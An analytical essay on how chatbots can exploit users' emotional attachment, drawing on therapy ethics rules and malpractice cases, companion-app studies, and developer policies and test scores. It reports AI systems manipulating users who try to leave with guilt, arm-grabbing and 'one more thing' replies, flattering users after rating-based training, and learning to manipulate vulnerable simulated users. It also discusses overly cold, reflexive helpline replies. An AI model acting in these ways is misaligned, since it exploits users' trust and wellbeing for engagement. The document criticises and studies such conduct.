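Someone exploits a user's attachment when they use it for their own ends and at her expense. A chatbot that always agrees can fail a user without anyone exploiting her. Therapists have long had rules against exploitation because patients often trust them, want to please them and dread losing them.

### The rule in human therapy

The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) forbids sex with current patients, and with former patients for at least two years after therapy ends. It also requires psychologists to refuse a professional role if a financial interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity or expose the client to exploitation (excerpted in Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, 2020).

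Psychiatrists have similar rules, and the American Psychiatric Association's *Opinions of the Ethics Committee on The Principles of Medical Ethics* (2025) applies them to members' questions. One member asked whether a psychiatrist could recommend an investment to a patient and collect a finder's fee. The committee said no, because psychiatrists should not use their position to influence a patient "in any way not directly relevant to the treatment goals". The committee also says psychiatrists may not hire a current patient or have a patient who is a lawyer handle their legal affairs. Whether a psychiatrist may buy a patient's house depends partly on the potential for exploitation.

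A patient can consent and still be exploited. Another psychiatrist wanted to take some successfully treated patients on a book tour, with their informed consent and at the publisher's expense. The committee objected that transference and the need to please him would probably strongly influence their consent. A stranger's agreement to a deal is fair evidence that she wants it, but a patient's is weaker evidence because the person asking has spent months encouraging her trust, and she may not be able to tell whether what he proposes is treatment.

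The committee applies similar reasoning after treatment ends. It told a divorced child psychiatrist not to date a woman he had counselled for a limited number of sessions, first with her husband and then about one of her children. Its reasons were that she had confided in him, might have developed a positive transference, and might want to return for help.

### How mishandled transference became malpractice

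In *Zipkin v. Freeman*, Judge Seiler (1968) described a psychiatrist who broke nearly all of these rules. Ada Margaret Zipkin, a Missouri farmer's wife, went to the psychiatrist, Robert Freeman, in 1959 with headaches and chronic diarrhoea. Both cleared up in about two months, but he told her they would return if she stopped treatment. She fell in love with him. By her account, he then had her leave her husband, put $14,000 into a farm he wanted, work in its fields, and sue her husband and brother. She also became his mistress. He told her that doing these things would make her well.

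A jury awarded the patient $17,000. Her psychiatrist Freeman's insurer refused to pay, arguing that his conduct was not a professional service, but Missouri's Supreme Court ruled against the insurer. Judge Seiler reasoned that psychiatrists expect patients to develop feelings for them and must handle those feelings properly, which Freeman had not done. He thought the patient would have been harmed even if there had been "ballroom dancing instead of sexual relations".

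Seiler also cited an English case from 1961, *Landau v. Werner*, in which a patient had fallen in love with her psychiatrist. Fearing that a sudden withdrawal would make her relapse, he took her out to tea and dinner for several months. Her condition deteriorated, and the courts awarded her £6,000. He apparently saw her socially to protect her, so someone can mishandle an attachment without wanting to exploit it.

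Only three of Missouri's seven judges, including Seiler, accepted the reasoning in *Zipkin*. Three others agreed with the result but thought much of Freeman's conduct, such as sending a patient to steal from her husband, was plain wrongdoing and had nothing to do with treatment.

In *Simmons v. United States* (1986), a federal appeals court upheld $150,000 in damages for Jerrie Simmons, whose counsellor at the government's Indian Health Service had begun a sexual relationship with her. Judge Tang wrote that courts had uniformly regarded mishandling transference as malpractice or gross negligence. He explained that the law treats therapists differently from lawyers, ministers and gynaecologists, who may also take advantage of people who trust them, because only therapists offer a treatment that depends on handling transference.

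The government argued that Simmons had sued too late. She had known about the affair and her unhappiness for years, but she blamed herself until a psychiatrist told her in 1983 that the counsellor's conduct had caused the damage. The court accepted that her transference and dependence had made the cause hard for her to see, and started the time limit from that conversation.

These courts used the psychology rather loosely. Tang's opinion calls countertransference the proper response to transference and describes it as a reaction that avoids emotional involvement, which is almost the reverse of what therapists mean by the word. The malpractice label was also useful because it made an insurer or the government liable for conduct that might otherwise have counted as a deliberate wrong. The Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, cited both cases in 1999 when it classed such conduct as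 negligent malpractice, which kept the claim outside an exception for intentional wrongs.

*Psychiatrist-Patient Boundary Issues Following Treatment Termination* objects that many therapists don't use the idea of transference or deny that it is valid, and questions whether it is scientific enough for courts. But the rule against exploiting patients can be justified without it, because a patient who depends on a therapist is easy to take advantage of, whether or not the therapist reminds her of her father. This matters for chatbots because there is better evidence that people become attached to them than that people transfer old relationships onto them.

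Tang's distinction makes it hard to apply these cases directly to chatbots. A general-purpose assistant doesn't offer a treatment based on transference, so a court could group it with the lawyers and ministers. The ethical reason for the rule applies to chatbots more easily.

### A test for exploitation

Two questions cover most of what the codes and cases have in common: whose interest does the attachment serve, and would the user endorse the conduct if someone explained it to her truthfully?

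A therapist who asks a patient whether she is angry with him uses her attachment, but to help her, and she would probably agree if he explained why. Neither was true of Freeman's farm, where he gained land and labour, and the woman involved went along because he had given her a false explanation.

The question about interests isn't enough to establish whether an attachment is being exploited, because therapists charge for their time and a company may earn money from a chatbot that does its users good. The question about endorsement is also unreliable, since an attached person may endorse almost anything. Zipkin could not recall a direction from Freeman that she had not tried to follow. It is therefore better to ask people before they become attached, or after some time away.

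### When a companion app won't say goodbye

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so their makers have a reason to keep users talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined what happens when a user tries to leave. People say goodbye to chatbots less often than to each other. In three sets of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, though the share was over half among some of the longest conversations.

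The team tested six apps with 200 farewells each. GPT-4o, playing the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers checked the replies for emotional manipulation and found it in 59% of those from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none. If goodbyes are as common on the five apps as in the other conversations, roughly 4 to 9% of conversations would include a manipulative reply.

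The team tested whether the replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies modelled on the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. Another 1,137 people each read one of the replies and said how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

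| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint (grabs the user's arm) | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer ("You're just going to leave?") | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
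| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Neglect ("I exist solely for you") | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times as much engagement is so large because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost no further messages. The most effective reply kept people for about 80 extra seconds.

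Participants spent some of that time trying to leave. In about three-quarters of the 250 conversations the researchers read in which the participant had answered the manipulative reply, the participant said again that they were going. Many were polite about it, and one responded to Jessie's arm-grabbing reply with "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Curiosity explained much of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out reply, while anger led people to send more messages without staying longer. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed, although some of the replies seem written to make them feel guilty.

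These participants had chatted with Jessie for only fifteen minutes. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the fear-of-missing-out reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. So the study shows how an app can exploit curiosity and good manners before any attachment forms. An appeal such as "I exist solely for you" might affect someone who has talked to the same companion every night for two years much more, but the experiments didn't include such people.

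Several participants complained about the experience on Reddit. They called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive", and it reminded one participant of a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide if he left her. In the separate group, replies that used restraint or neglect made people more eager to quit the app, warn others about it and see its maker sued. The fear-of-missing-out reply, which was the most effective tactic, had none of these effects, so a company could use it with little risk of a backlash.

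*When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) reports De Freitas's view that people are not very good at noticing that tactic. Participants still rated the reply as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, though they didn't hold it against the app. *The Prompt* (HBS AI Institute, 2026) adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people in the conversation when they perceive an intent to manipulate them. The tactic therefore does badly on the question about endorsement, because it loses some of its force once people see its purpose. It also does badly on the question about interests, because people who stayed longer because of it expected no more enjoyment from continuing than the comparison group did.

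It is less clear that anyone designed the replies to have this effect. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from developers' instructions or emerge from training. On three of the apps, the team picked popular characters at random, and a possessive boyfriend may grab the user's arm because his creator wrote him that way. Flourish, an app run as a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can let people leave, but one app is not enough evidence that the business model is the reason.

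### From ratings to attachment

Manipulation of this kind could also develop without anyone planning it. When developers train an assistant on people's ratings, a slight preference for warmth can become a strong habit. Suppose raters choose the warmer of two equally useful replies 55% of the time. The model that learns to predict their choices will score the warmer reply higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Under the usual method, training then moves the assistant towards

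new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

where β sets how closely the assistant must stick to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1 and the assistant used to write warm and cool replies equally often, it would end up writing the warm one about 88% of the time. Real training only approximates this formula, but it usually exaggerates preferences in the same way.

There is direct evidence that people reward such replies. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred answers that took their side, and Sharma and colleagues found that users approved more of conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or choices. Immediate ratings may also overstate how much people like warmth, since relationship-seeking models became less appealing over a month in the British trial.

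There is also direct evidence that training on user ratings can change a model's behaviour, at least for flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it praised and agreed with them excessively. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this weakened another signal that had limited sycophancy. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the problem "was not treated as a launch-blocking safety concern".

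In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, a few of whom would reward manipulation. The models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while treating the others normally. Real users are harder to read than simulated ones, but the result shows that good average behaviour can hide the exploitation of a vulnerable minority.

The claim that training on user ratings makes people more attached to a model is still an inference. Kirk and colleagues linked attachment to relationship-seeking behaviour, which became more common in newer models, but developers may have made those models warmer on purpose. Researchers could test the claim by training two copies of a model, one with user ratings and one without, and comparing how attached people became to each over several months. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

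Vecchione and colleagues describe general-purpose models as optimised for engagement. Their evidence is an interview study of 18 Americans who used such models for emotional support, and interviews with users can't establish what a developer trained a model to do. The interviews do show that reliance can develop gradually. Most participants had started with work, study or other practical tasks, and one noticed the change only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University project to find early warning signs of unhealthy attachment in court documents and simulated conversations.

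The test can have different results for the same warm manner. A woman who has just come home from a funeral might be happy to learn that her chatbot is gentle because people like gentleness. If she asks whether to leave her husband, she would probably object to learning that it takes her side for the same reason. The company gains a satisfied customer in both cases, so the result depends mostly on whether she would endorse the reason for the chatbot's behavior.

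### If warmth is what users want

Defenders of warm chatbots can fairly say that users choose them and often benefit. Participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study valued being able to talk at any hour without feeling judged. One said it made life "a lot less lonely", and another could not afford $200 for therapy. Many knew the risks and kept using chatbots. A rule that made every chatbot cold would remove these benefits without offering these users anything in return.

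However, people can be exploited even when they benefit. Zipkin's headaches and diarrhoea disappeared in the first two months, and a psychiatrist who testified for her called this a "terrific improvement". Her trust in Freeman grew partly because he had helped her, and he exploited her afterwards. Some participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study likewise described both real support and dependence. The team recruited people who already used chatbots at least weekly for their emotional health, so the study can't show how often either occurs.

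A user who chooses a chatbot also doesn't necessarily endorse everything it does. One participant said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through, but I don't." Someone in that position may welcome a chatbot that listens and still object when it pleads with them to stay. Developers can provide the listening without the pleading, since the neutral farewell in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment came at the end of the same friendly conversation. The objection is therefore a good reason not to ban warmth, but it is a poor defence of making it hard to leave.

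### What the law requires

Lawmakers in nearly every US state have introduced bills on chatbot safety in the past two years. Karpas reports that most of these bills rely on telling users that they are talking to a machine. California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to give this notice where a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement.

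New York's law, in force since November 2025, likewise requires a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. It also requires telling users at the start of a conversation and every three hours that the companion is not human. Neither law, as enacted, prohibits a companion from pleading with an adult who says goodbye. Reminders are unlikely to solve that problem, because the people who stayed to hear what Jessie had to say already knew she was an AI.

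China's internet regulator proposed stricter rules in December 2025. The draft would bar providers from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of human contact a design goal. Providers would have to give users a reminder after two hours of continuous use and act when a user shows signs of dependence. Companion services would also have to offer an easy way to exit and stop promptly when a user asks to leave, which would rule out most of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues found.

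## How a model can respond to attachment without exploiting it

Under most chatbot laws, developers largely decide how a model answers someone who has grown attached to it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published what they want their models to do, and OpenAI has also published test scores.

### What developers say their models should do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public rulebook that gives each rule a level of authority. Users and businesses building on the model can override weaker defaults, but nobody outside OpenAI can override a root rule. One root rule, "Respect real-world ties", forbids the model from engaging in any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for relationships with people. The model also may not start flirting or otherwise escalate emotional closeness.

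In one of the sample replies illustrating the rule, a user asks whether it is okay to be developing romantic feelings for the model. The model may say that closeness is natural after many meaningful conversations, and that the feelings are fine unless they make him withdraw from what matters in his life. It may not say that it returns his feelings or sees him as others never could. If another user says she feels lonely tonight, the model may offer to talk but may not say it wishes it could hold her.

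The rule about goodbyes is weaker because it is only a default, so a company that builds a companion app on an OpenAI model can switch it off. Under this rule, the model should answer a farewell with a farewell, which would exclude all five manipulative replies that De Freitas and colleagues tested. If a company switches it off, the root rule would probably still exclude "I exist solely for you", but it is less likely to exclude "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept people in the conversation longest.

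*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude and relies more on judgement than on rules. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", which is close to the second question in the test for exploitation. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The document calls flattery and fostering isolation corrosive, but it also calls paternalism and moralising disrespectful. Guidance this general can fit unusual cases, but it is hard for an outsider to tell when Claude has broken it.

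These documents describe how developers intend their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, and Askell and colleagues make a similar admission about Claude. One reason, according to *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post by OpenAI staff, is that deliberate design choices also generalise into behaviour nobody intended.

### What OpenAI's tests measure

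In October 2025, OpenAI added "emotional reliance" to its standard tests, defining it as signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. That is closer to emotional dependence than to an attachment bond. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment, or roughly 1.2 million of the about 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

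With advice from clinicians, the company wrote guides to good and bad replies, trained GPT-5 on them and compared the result with earlier models.

| Test of the updated GPT-5 | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 1,000 difficult conversations, graded automatically | GPT-5 from August 2025 | 97% compliance, up from 50% |
| 507 replies in difficult conversations, judged by clinicians | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |
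| Recent real conversations | GPT-5 from August 2025 | About 80% fewer replies that fell short |

The clinicians' verdict is the most trustworthy of these results, but OpenAI reports it only as a relative drop. The 42% drop could be from 50% of replies to 29%, or from 10% to about 6%. Clinicians also disagreed fairly often. Their rate of agreement ranged from 71% to 77% across the three subjects they judged, which included suicide and psychosis, while random yes-or-no judgments would agree about half the time.

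The automatic grades are easier to inflate. OpenAI uses language models as graders, and if they apply the guides used in training, a high score partly shows that the model has learned the graders' criteria.

The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the developer's report on the model's safety tests, includes August 2026 scores from a harder test. In this test, simulated users try to draw out bad replies over long conversations, reacting to what the model has just written, and graders check every reply instead of only the last. On emotional reliance, 96.1% of replies from GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.5% from GPT-5.6 Luna kept to the policy, compared with 98.9% for the model they replaced. Sol's fall was not statistically significant, and OpenAI considers Sol largely comparable with its predecessor on reliance. OpenAI also saw no rise in undesirable replies in trials with real users.

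Scoring each reply separately makes long conversations look safer than they are. If failures were independent, a conversation with 20 replies at 96.1% would have a 55% chance of containing at least one failure (1 − 0.961²⁰). At 98.9%, the chance would be 20%. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures, and OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases. The system card doesn't give the number or length of the conversations or include any transcripts, so outsiders can't work out the true rate.

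OpenAI added stricter rules for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025, according to *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). On a separate test of these rules, Sol scored 92.1% for emotional reliance and Luna 92.7%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, did better than Sol on this test, though its largest gains were on other subjects such as eating disorders. Astra should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age.

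Anthropic has published less that bears directly on attachment. It did not design Claude for emotional support, though it wants to avoid AI that exploits people's emotions for engagement or revenue. A post on users' wellbeing concentrates on suicide, self-harm, and sycophancy. A test for sycophancy would not detect a model that disagrees with a user about her marriage and then encourages her attachment by telling her it loves her.

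OpenAI's scores rate only the model's replies, so they don't measure what happens to users. A model could follow the policy in every message while a user cancels more and more plans.

### Tests from outside the companies

Models do worse on independent tests, partly because more things count as problems. In 2025 Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, Giada Pistilli and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face published INTIMA, a set of 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours that arise when people treat a chatbot as a companion. It classifies each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or doing neither. Kaffee and colleagues tested Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4, and all four reinforced companionship much more often than they set boundaries.

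This is compatible with OpenAI's high scores, because a friendly reply that makes the model sound like a person can count as reinforcement in INTIMA without breaking any rule in the *Model Spec*. Some of that friendliness is probably harmless, so a low score for boundaries doesn't prove exploitation. Developers have also since replaced all four models, and single prompts can't show whether a model keeps its limits over weeks.

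HumaneBench, which the group Building Humane Technology released later in 2025, tested how much models' behavior depends on their instructions, using about 800 scenarios and some 15 models. Roughly two-thirds of the models became actively harmful when told to disregard users' wellbeing. Even without that instruction, most encouraged more conversation when users showed signs of unhealthy use, such as chatting for hours. The first result is more worrying for companion apps, because their makers write the instructions.

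### From the first signs of attachment to the ending

Clinical practice suggests that the first step in handling attachment is to find out whether the patient is attached at all. The AWARE interview guide helps clinicians do this with patients who use AI. Hudon and colleagues gave attachment its own set of questions in the guide because a tie to a chatbot can matter clinically even if the patient is functioning well. They based the guide on the literature, and nobody has validated it yet.

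Attachment of the kind OpenAI looks for is so rare that it is hard for a model to identify reliably. Suppose a detector caught 90% of attached users and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest. At OpenAI's estimated rate, 150 of every 100,000 users would be attached. The detector would flag 135 of them along with about 1,000 others, so nearly nine in ten flags would be mistakes. A model that detects possible attachment should therefore respond in a way that does no harm if the user isn't attached, such as asking a question.

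The next step is to acknowledge the feeling. Expert therapists agreed that therapists should validate a patient's experience when repairing a rupture, and the same seems right here. The model should acknowledge only feelings the user has expressed, since clinicians in Lee and colleagues' study disliked replies that assumed other feelings. Acknowledgement may also strengthen the attachment, because people feel close to chatbots that make them feel understood. No study seems to have tested acknowledgement on its own.

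Therapists explain early on what they can and cannot offer, and a model should be as truthful about what it is. OpenAI rejects two answers to a sad user who asks how the model is doing. In one, the model pretends that cosmic rays have been getting it down, and in the other, it says it is a language model without feelings. The approved answer is that it is "chugging along as always" but would like to hear about the user. This works as small talk, but someone who sincerely asks whether the model cares about her should get a plainer answer.

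Honesty about memory is easier to overlook. When a ChatGPT conversation grows very long, the model stops receiving some of it, and the user may not know. The model's claim to remember her first message may then be fabricated.

*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) draws on diaries, interviews and chat transcripts from 24 people who often used AI for emotional support. The chatbots' personal, positive language seemed to discourage users from remembering that they were talking to a machine. This is an interpretation of a small sample, but it suggests that users won't keep a single opening disclaimer in mind. Woebot regularly reminded its users that it was a machine and still got high bond scores, so such reminders need not prevent a bond.

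Avoiding inducements to stay has the best evidence of any step. Therapists do something similar when they finish on time and don't seek extra contact. In the experiment with the companion Jessie, people who got a polite farewell left within seconds. OpenAI also promises to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", but the company still has to decide which time is beneficial.

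Therapists routinely ask patients who else they can turn to. OpenAI trains its models to encourage contact with other people, but it publishes no separate score for how often the models do this. It is also unknown whether users then call anyone.

Limits also have to stay the same from week to week. Therapists call their fixed arrangements the frame, which includes the length of sessions and the rules about contact outside them. If a chatbot will refuse to play someone's girlfriend, it should refuse on the first evening, because a refusal after six months feels like a rejection, as many Replika users found. Written instructions alone are weak protection, since simulated users in Kirk and colleagues' tests could talk models out of them. OpenAI's simulated conversations come closest to testing whether limits stay consistent, but they don't last for months.

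The last step is to prepare for endings, as therapists do. A model usually can't do this alone because it has no information about when its developer will retire it, so the developer has to give notice. The model can then help the user save what she wants to keep and decide where she will look for support. No trial has compared users who got notice with users who didn't.

### Three replies to one remark

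Suppose a woman spends an evening telling a general-purpose assistant about an argument at work, then writes that it listens to her in a way her mother never did.

One possible reply encourages the attachment: "Hearing that means everything to me. Your mother never saw you the way I do, and I'll always be here." The user might well rate this reply highly. But the model has claimed a feeling, criticized a woman it knows from one sentence, and promised a permanence that its developer can't guarantee. It has also presented itself as the better parent, which gives the user a reason to prefer it to people.

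Another reply rebuffs her: "I'm an AI and can't form relationships. If you are struggling, please contact a licensed therapist." Nothing in this is false, but it corrects her when she had only mentioned something painful, without proposing a relationship or asking for help. Users in *Beyond the Single Turn* took impersonal wording like this to mean they might have done something wrong. A woman used to nobody listening could easily feel unheard again.

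A good reply to the remark might be: "It sounds as if you went a long time without anyone hearing you out. I'm an AI, so I don't get tired or need a turn to talk, and that makes listening easier for me than for a person. What was it like to say all this tonight?"

The first sentence stays close to what she wrote, with no judgment of her mother. The second is truthful about the model, which is useful here because it explains why a friend who interrupts may still care about her. The question lets her decide whether to say more about her mother, go back to the row at work or stop.

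The reply doesn't recommend a therapist, since nothing she has written suggests that she needs one. It also doesn't yet ask whether she could tell a friend, because right after such a disclosure that question could sound like an attempt to get rid of her. The question would fit better a message or two later, perhaps with an offer to help her work out how to start that conversation.

OpenAI has published a sample reply to a similar remark, from a user who likes talking to AI more than to real people. The model says it is glad, explains that it is there to add to what people give, not replace it, and describes what other people can offer. Then it asks what makes these conversations feel easier. The question is the best part, because someone who fears being judged needs different help from someone whose friends are always busy. But the user has to read a short lecture first. The model also offers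 to be there "anytime", which is an odd promise in a reply meant to discourage reliance.

Nobody appears to have compared such replies in a trial. Researchers could randomly assign attached users to models that each reply in one of these ways, then ask the users a month later whether they had felt dismissed and how often they had spent time with other people.

### Whether to interpret transference aloud

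A psychodynamic therapist might go further and suggest that the woman is looking for a mother in the person listening to her. A general-purpose assistant should not volunteer this interpretation.

In the Norwegian trial, transference interpretations seemed to help only patients with a history of poor relationships. Clinicians had assessed that history before treatment began, whereas an assistant may know only what the user has typed in the current conversation. The therapists also had a year of weekly sessions in which to notice a bad reaction and correct it. Frequent interpretations may do harm even when skilled therapists make them, and a model has no natural limit on how often it makes them.

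Unlike a therapy patient, a user who asks for help with a dispute at work has not agreed to have her feelings examined. Under OpenAI's default rules, its models should not make unprompted personal comments. Interpreting her attachment as transference might also be wrong, since no experiment has yet shown that people transfer old relationships onto chatbots, and she may simply like not being interrupted.

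The best argument for interpretation is that users who become attached may be more likely than others to benefit from it, so refusing to discuss the attachment with them would be a loss. If the woman asks why she feels so strongly about a chatbot, the model can mention her mother as one possibility, because she made the comparison herself. It should add that developers train chatbots to be patient and agreeable, which would also appeal to people who had good mothers. The right place to test whether interpretation helps would be a therapy chatbot with consenting users and supervision by clinicians.

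### When a model is too cold

A developer worried about attachment could make its model distant with everyone, and OpenAI's reliance scores might not reveal the mistake. A model that answered every personal remark with a helpline number would rarely violate the policy, so it could score close to 100%.

A good test of how a model responds to attachment would count cold replies as failures, along with exploitative ones. OpenAI already does something similar for harmful requests by plotting how safely a model handles them against how helpful it is with legitimate ones. On that comparison, Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental caveats. A similar chart for attachment would show whether a model had become safer or just less friendly.

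Coldness can also do harm. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who said goodbye to the coldest model were the most likely to feel worse about it afterwards. Askell and colleagues worry that if they trained Claude always to recommend professional help when emotions come up, even when this isn't in the person's interest, it might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. They allow businesses to stop Claude from discussing emotionally difficult topics. That is sensible for an airline's help desk, but in a companion app it would produce the abrupt refusals that hurt people.

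Another objection is that adults are entitled to choose their own company. A man who has been happier since he began talking to a chatbot every night may not want it to keep asking about his friends. But most of the rules only restrict what the model does, such as telling him that people will let him down, and he can still prefer it to people. Encouraging him to see friends is harder to defend, especially if the model does it every time. Raising the subject once and accepting his answer would respect his choice better. His case is difficult to judge under OpenAI's root rule, which covers any relationship that undermines his desire for human company, because he may have had little of that desire to begin with.

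For people who have no one else, advice to call a friend is little better than a rebuff. They may not be able to get professional help either. Volpato and colleagues cite estimates that at least 70% of people with mental illness worldwide receive no treatment. The French trial found that daily personal conversations with AI made people slightly lonelier on average, but that average doesn't show what would happen to someone who lost their only source of conversation.

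If the woman in the example replied that she had nobody to tell, the model should believe her and keep listening. It could ask whether there had ever been someone, or whether she saw any of the same people each week, at work or at a bus stop. Under OpenAI's rules for conversations about mental health, the model must also never change the subject or leave. A person with few other people to talk to is easier to exploit, so the ban on pleading and false promises matters more for her than for a user with an active social life.

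## Alliance measures as tools for evaluating models

Scores like OpenAI's measure how often a model's replies follow a policy. To measure how well people work with a model, a developer can ask users, have trained observers read conversations, have another model score them, or replace the users with simulated clients. Psychologists developed most of the underlying scales for human therapy, and each method has different weaknesses.

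| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users' questionnaires | Users' answers after some days or weeks | Scores for goals, tasks and bond | Politeness and flattery raise scores, and people who quit give none |
| Observers' coding | Transcripts and trained readers | Alliance ratings, or a record of ruptures and repairs | Readers can't see what users never typed, and the work is slow |
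| Scoring by language models | Transcripts | Predicted scores, sometimes with reasons | Polite wording passes for a good alliance |
| Simulated clients | Profiles of invented patients | Whole conversations, scored by a judge model | Invented patients cooperate too readily |

### What users can judge about a chatbot

The goal and task items of the WAI-SR apply fairly well to chatbots. A user can judge whether she and the chatbot agree on what she should work on, or whether an exercise is likely to help, without any opinion about what the chatbot feels.

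The four bond items cover whether the therapist likes, respects, appreciates and cares about the patient. When researchers replace "therapist" with a product's name, users have to attribute feelings to a machine or give it a low score for having none. A chatbot that truthfully says it has no feelings could therefore score lower than one that claims to care about its users.

Other questionnaires have the same problem. *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance* criticises the habit of adapting the Agnew Relationship Measure, another alliance scale, by simply replacing "clinician" with "program". One item then asks whether the program seems bored or impatient. Almost any program would do well on that item, so it can't distinguish good programs from bad ones.

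That study of internet treatments kept only four of the scale's 12 items, which experts and users had judged relevant in earlier research. They cover whether the user feels friendly towards the program, has confidence in it, can express thoughts and feelings openly to it, and finds it supportive. All four concern the user's experience, so someone who is sure that software feels nothing can still answer them.

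A longer adaptation, the Mobile Agnew Relationship Measure, has 25 items on bond, partnership, confidence, openness and the client's initiative. Von Wulffen, Marciniak and colleagues translated it into German (*German Version of the Mobile Agnew Relationship Measure*, 2023). Schäfer and colleagues used both this scale and the WAI-SR with Clare, but doubt that either measures the same process with an AI as with a therapist.

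The shortest option is the Digital Working Alliance Inventory, which *Digital mental health apps and the therapeutic alliance* proposed in 2019. It has six items on goals, tasks and bond, each rated from 1 to 7. In *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial*, the plan for a study of an app for adolescents, the example of a bond item is that the app "encouraged me to accomplish tasks and make progress". This wording avoids asking about a machine's feelings, but users might give the item the top rating because of a daily notification alone.

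Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer the items in a scale. It is close to 1 when people who agree with one item also agree with the rest, and values above 0.7 usually count as acceptable. For the six digital items, Bernaerts found an alpha of 0.73 among students and 0.83 among the general public, using a Dutch translation that nobody had tested beforehand. In *Engagement With Meditation Apps*, alpha was 0.85 for the whole scale but only 0.40 for the items about tasks.

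The six-item total may therefore be enough for a quick check, but it can't show whether a new version of a model gives better help or just seems friendlier. The WAI-SR is better for that because it has four items for each of its three parts. According to *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents*, earlier research found an alpha above 0.80 and support for treating the three parts as separate, though in psychotherapy rather than with chatbots.

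A high alpha also doesn't show what people mean by their answers. Watson-Gaze (2017) interviewed therapy clients about how they understood the items of the Working Alliance Inventory, because researchers knew little about this even for human therapists. Similar interviews with chatbot users would be inexpensive. Until someone does them, researchers studying chatbots could sensibly keep the WAI-SR's eight goal and task items, replace its bond items with the four items about the user's own experience, and report the three scores separately.

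### What observers can see in a transcript

The Working Alliance Inventory has a version that observers can use to rate the alliance from a recording. Agreement between raters is usually reported as an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when they agree perfectly and near 0 when their ratings are unrelated. Two small validation studies, in Brazil and Indonesia, found moderate agreement (0.67 and 0.63).

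Observers may agree with one another and still differ from the patient. Even therapists, who are in the room, know only roughly how their patients see the alliance. *A meta-analytic examination of client–therapist perspectives of the working alliance* (Tryon, Blackwell and Hammel, 2007) pooled 53 studies and found that patients' and therapists' ratings correlated at 0.36, with patients giving higher ratings (d = 0.63). A gap between an observer's score and a user's score is therefore normal and doesn't show which of them is wrong.

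The 3RS gives a developer more to act on because it records particular ruptures and what the therapist did about them. In *Rupture Resolution Rating System (3RS)*, Eubanks, Lubitz and colleagues (2019) tested the system on early sessions from 42 cases of cognitive behavioural therapy. *Mentalization-based treatment versus bona fide treatment for patients with borderline personality disorder*, a trial protocol, cites agreement of 0.85 to 0.98 between coders.

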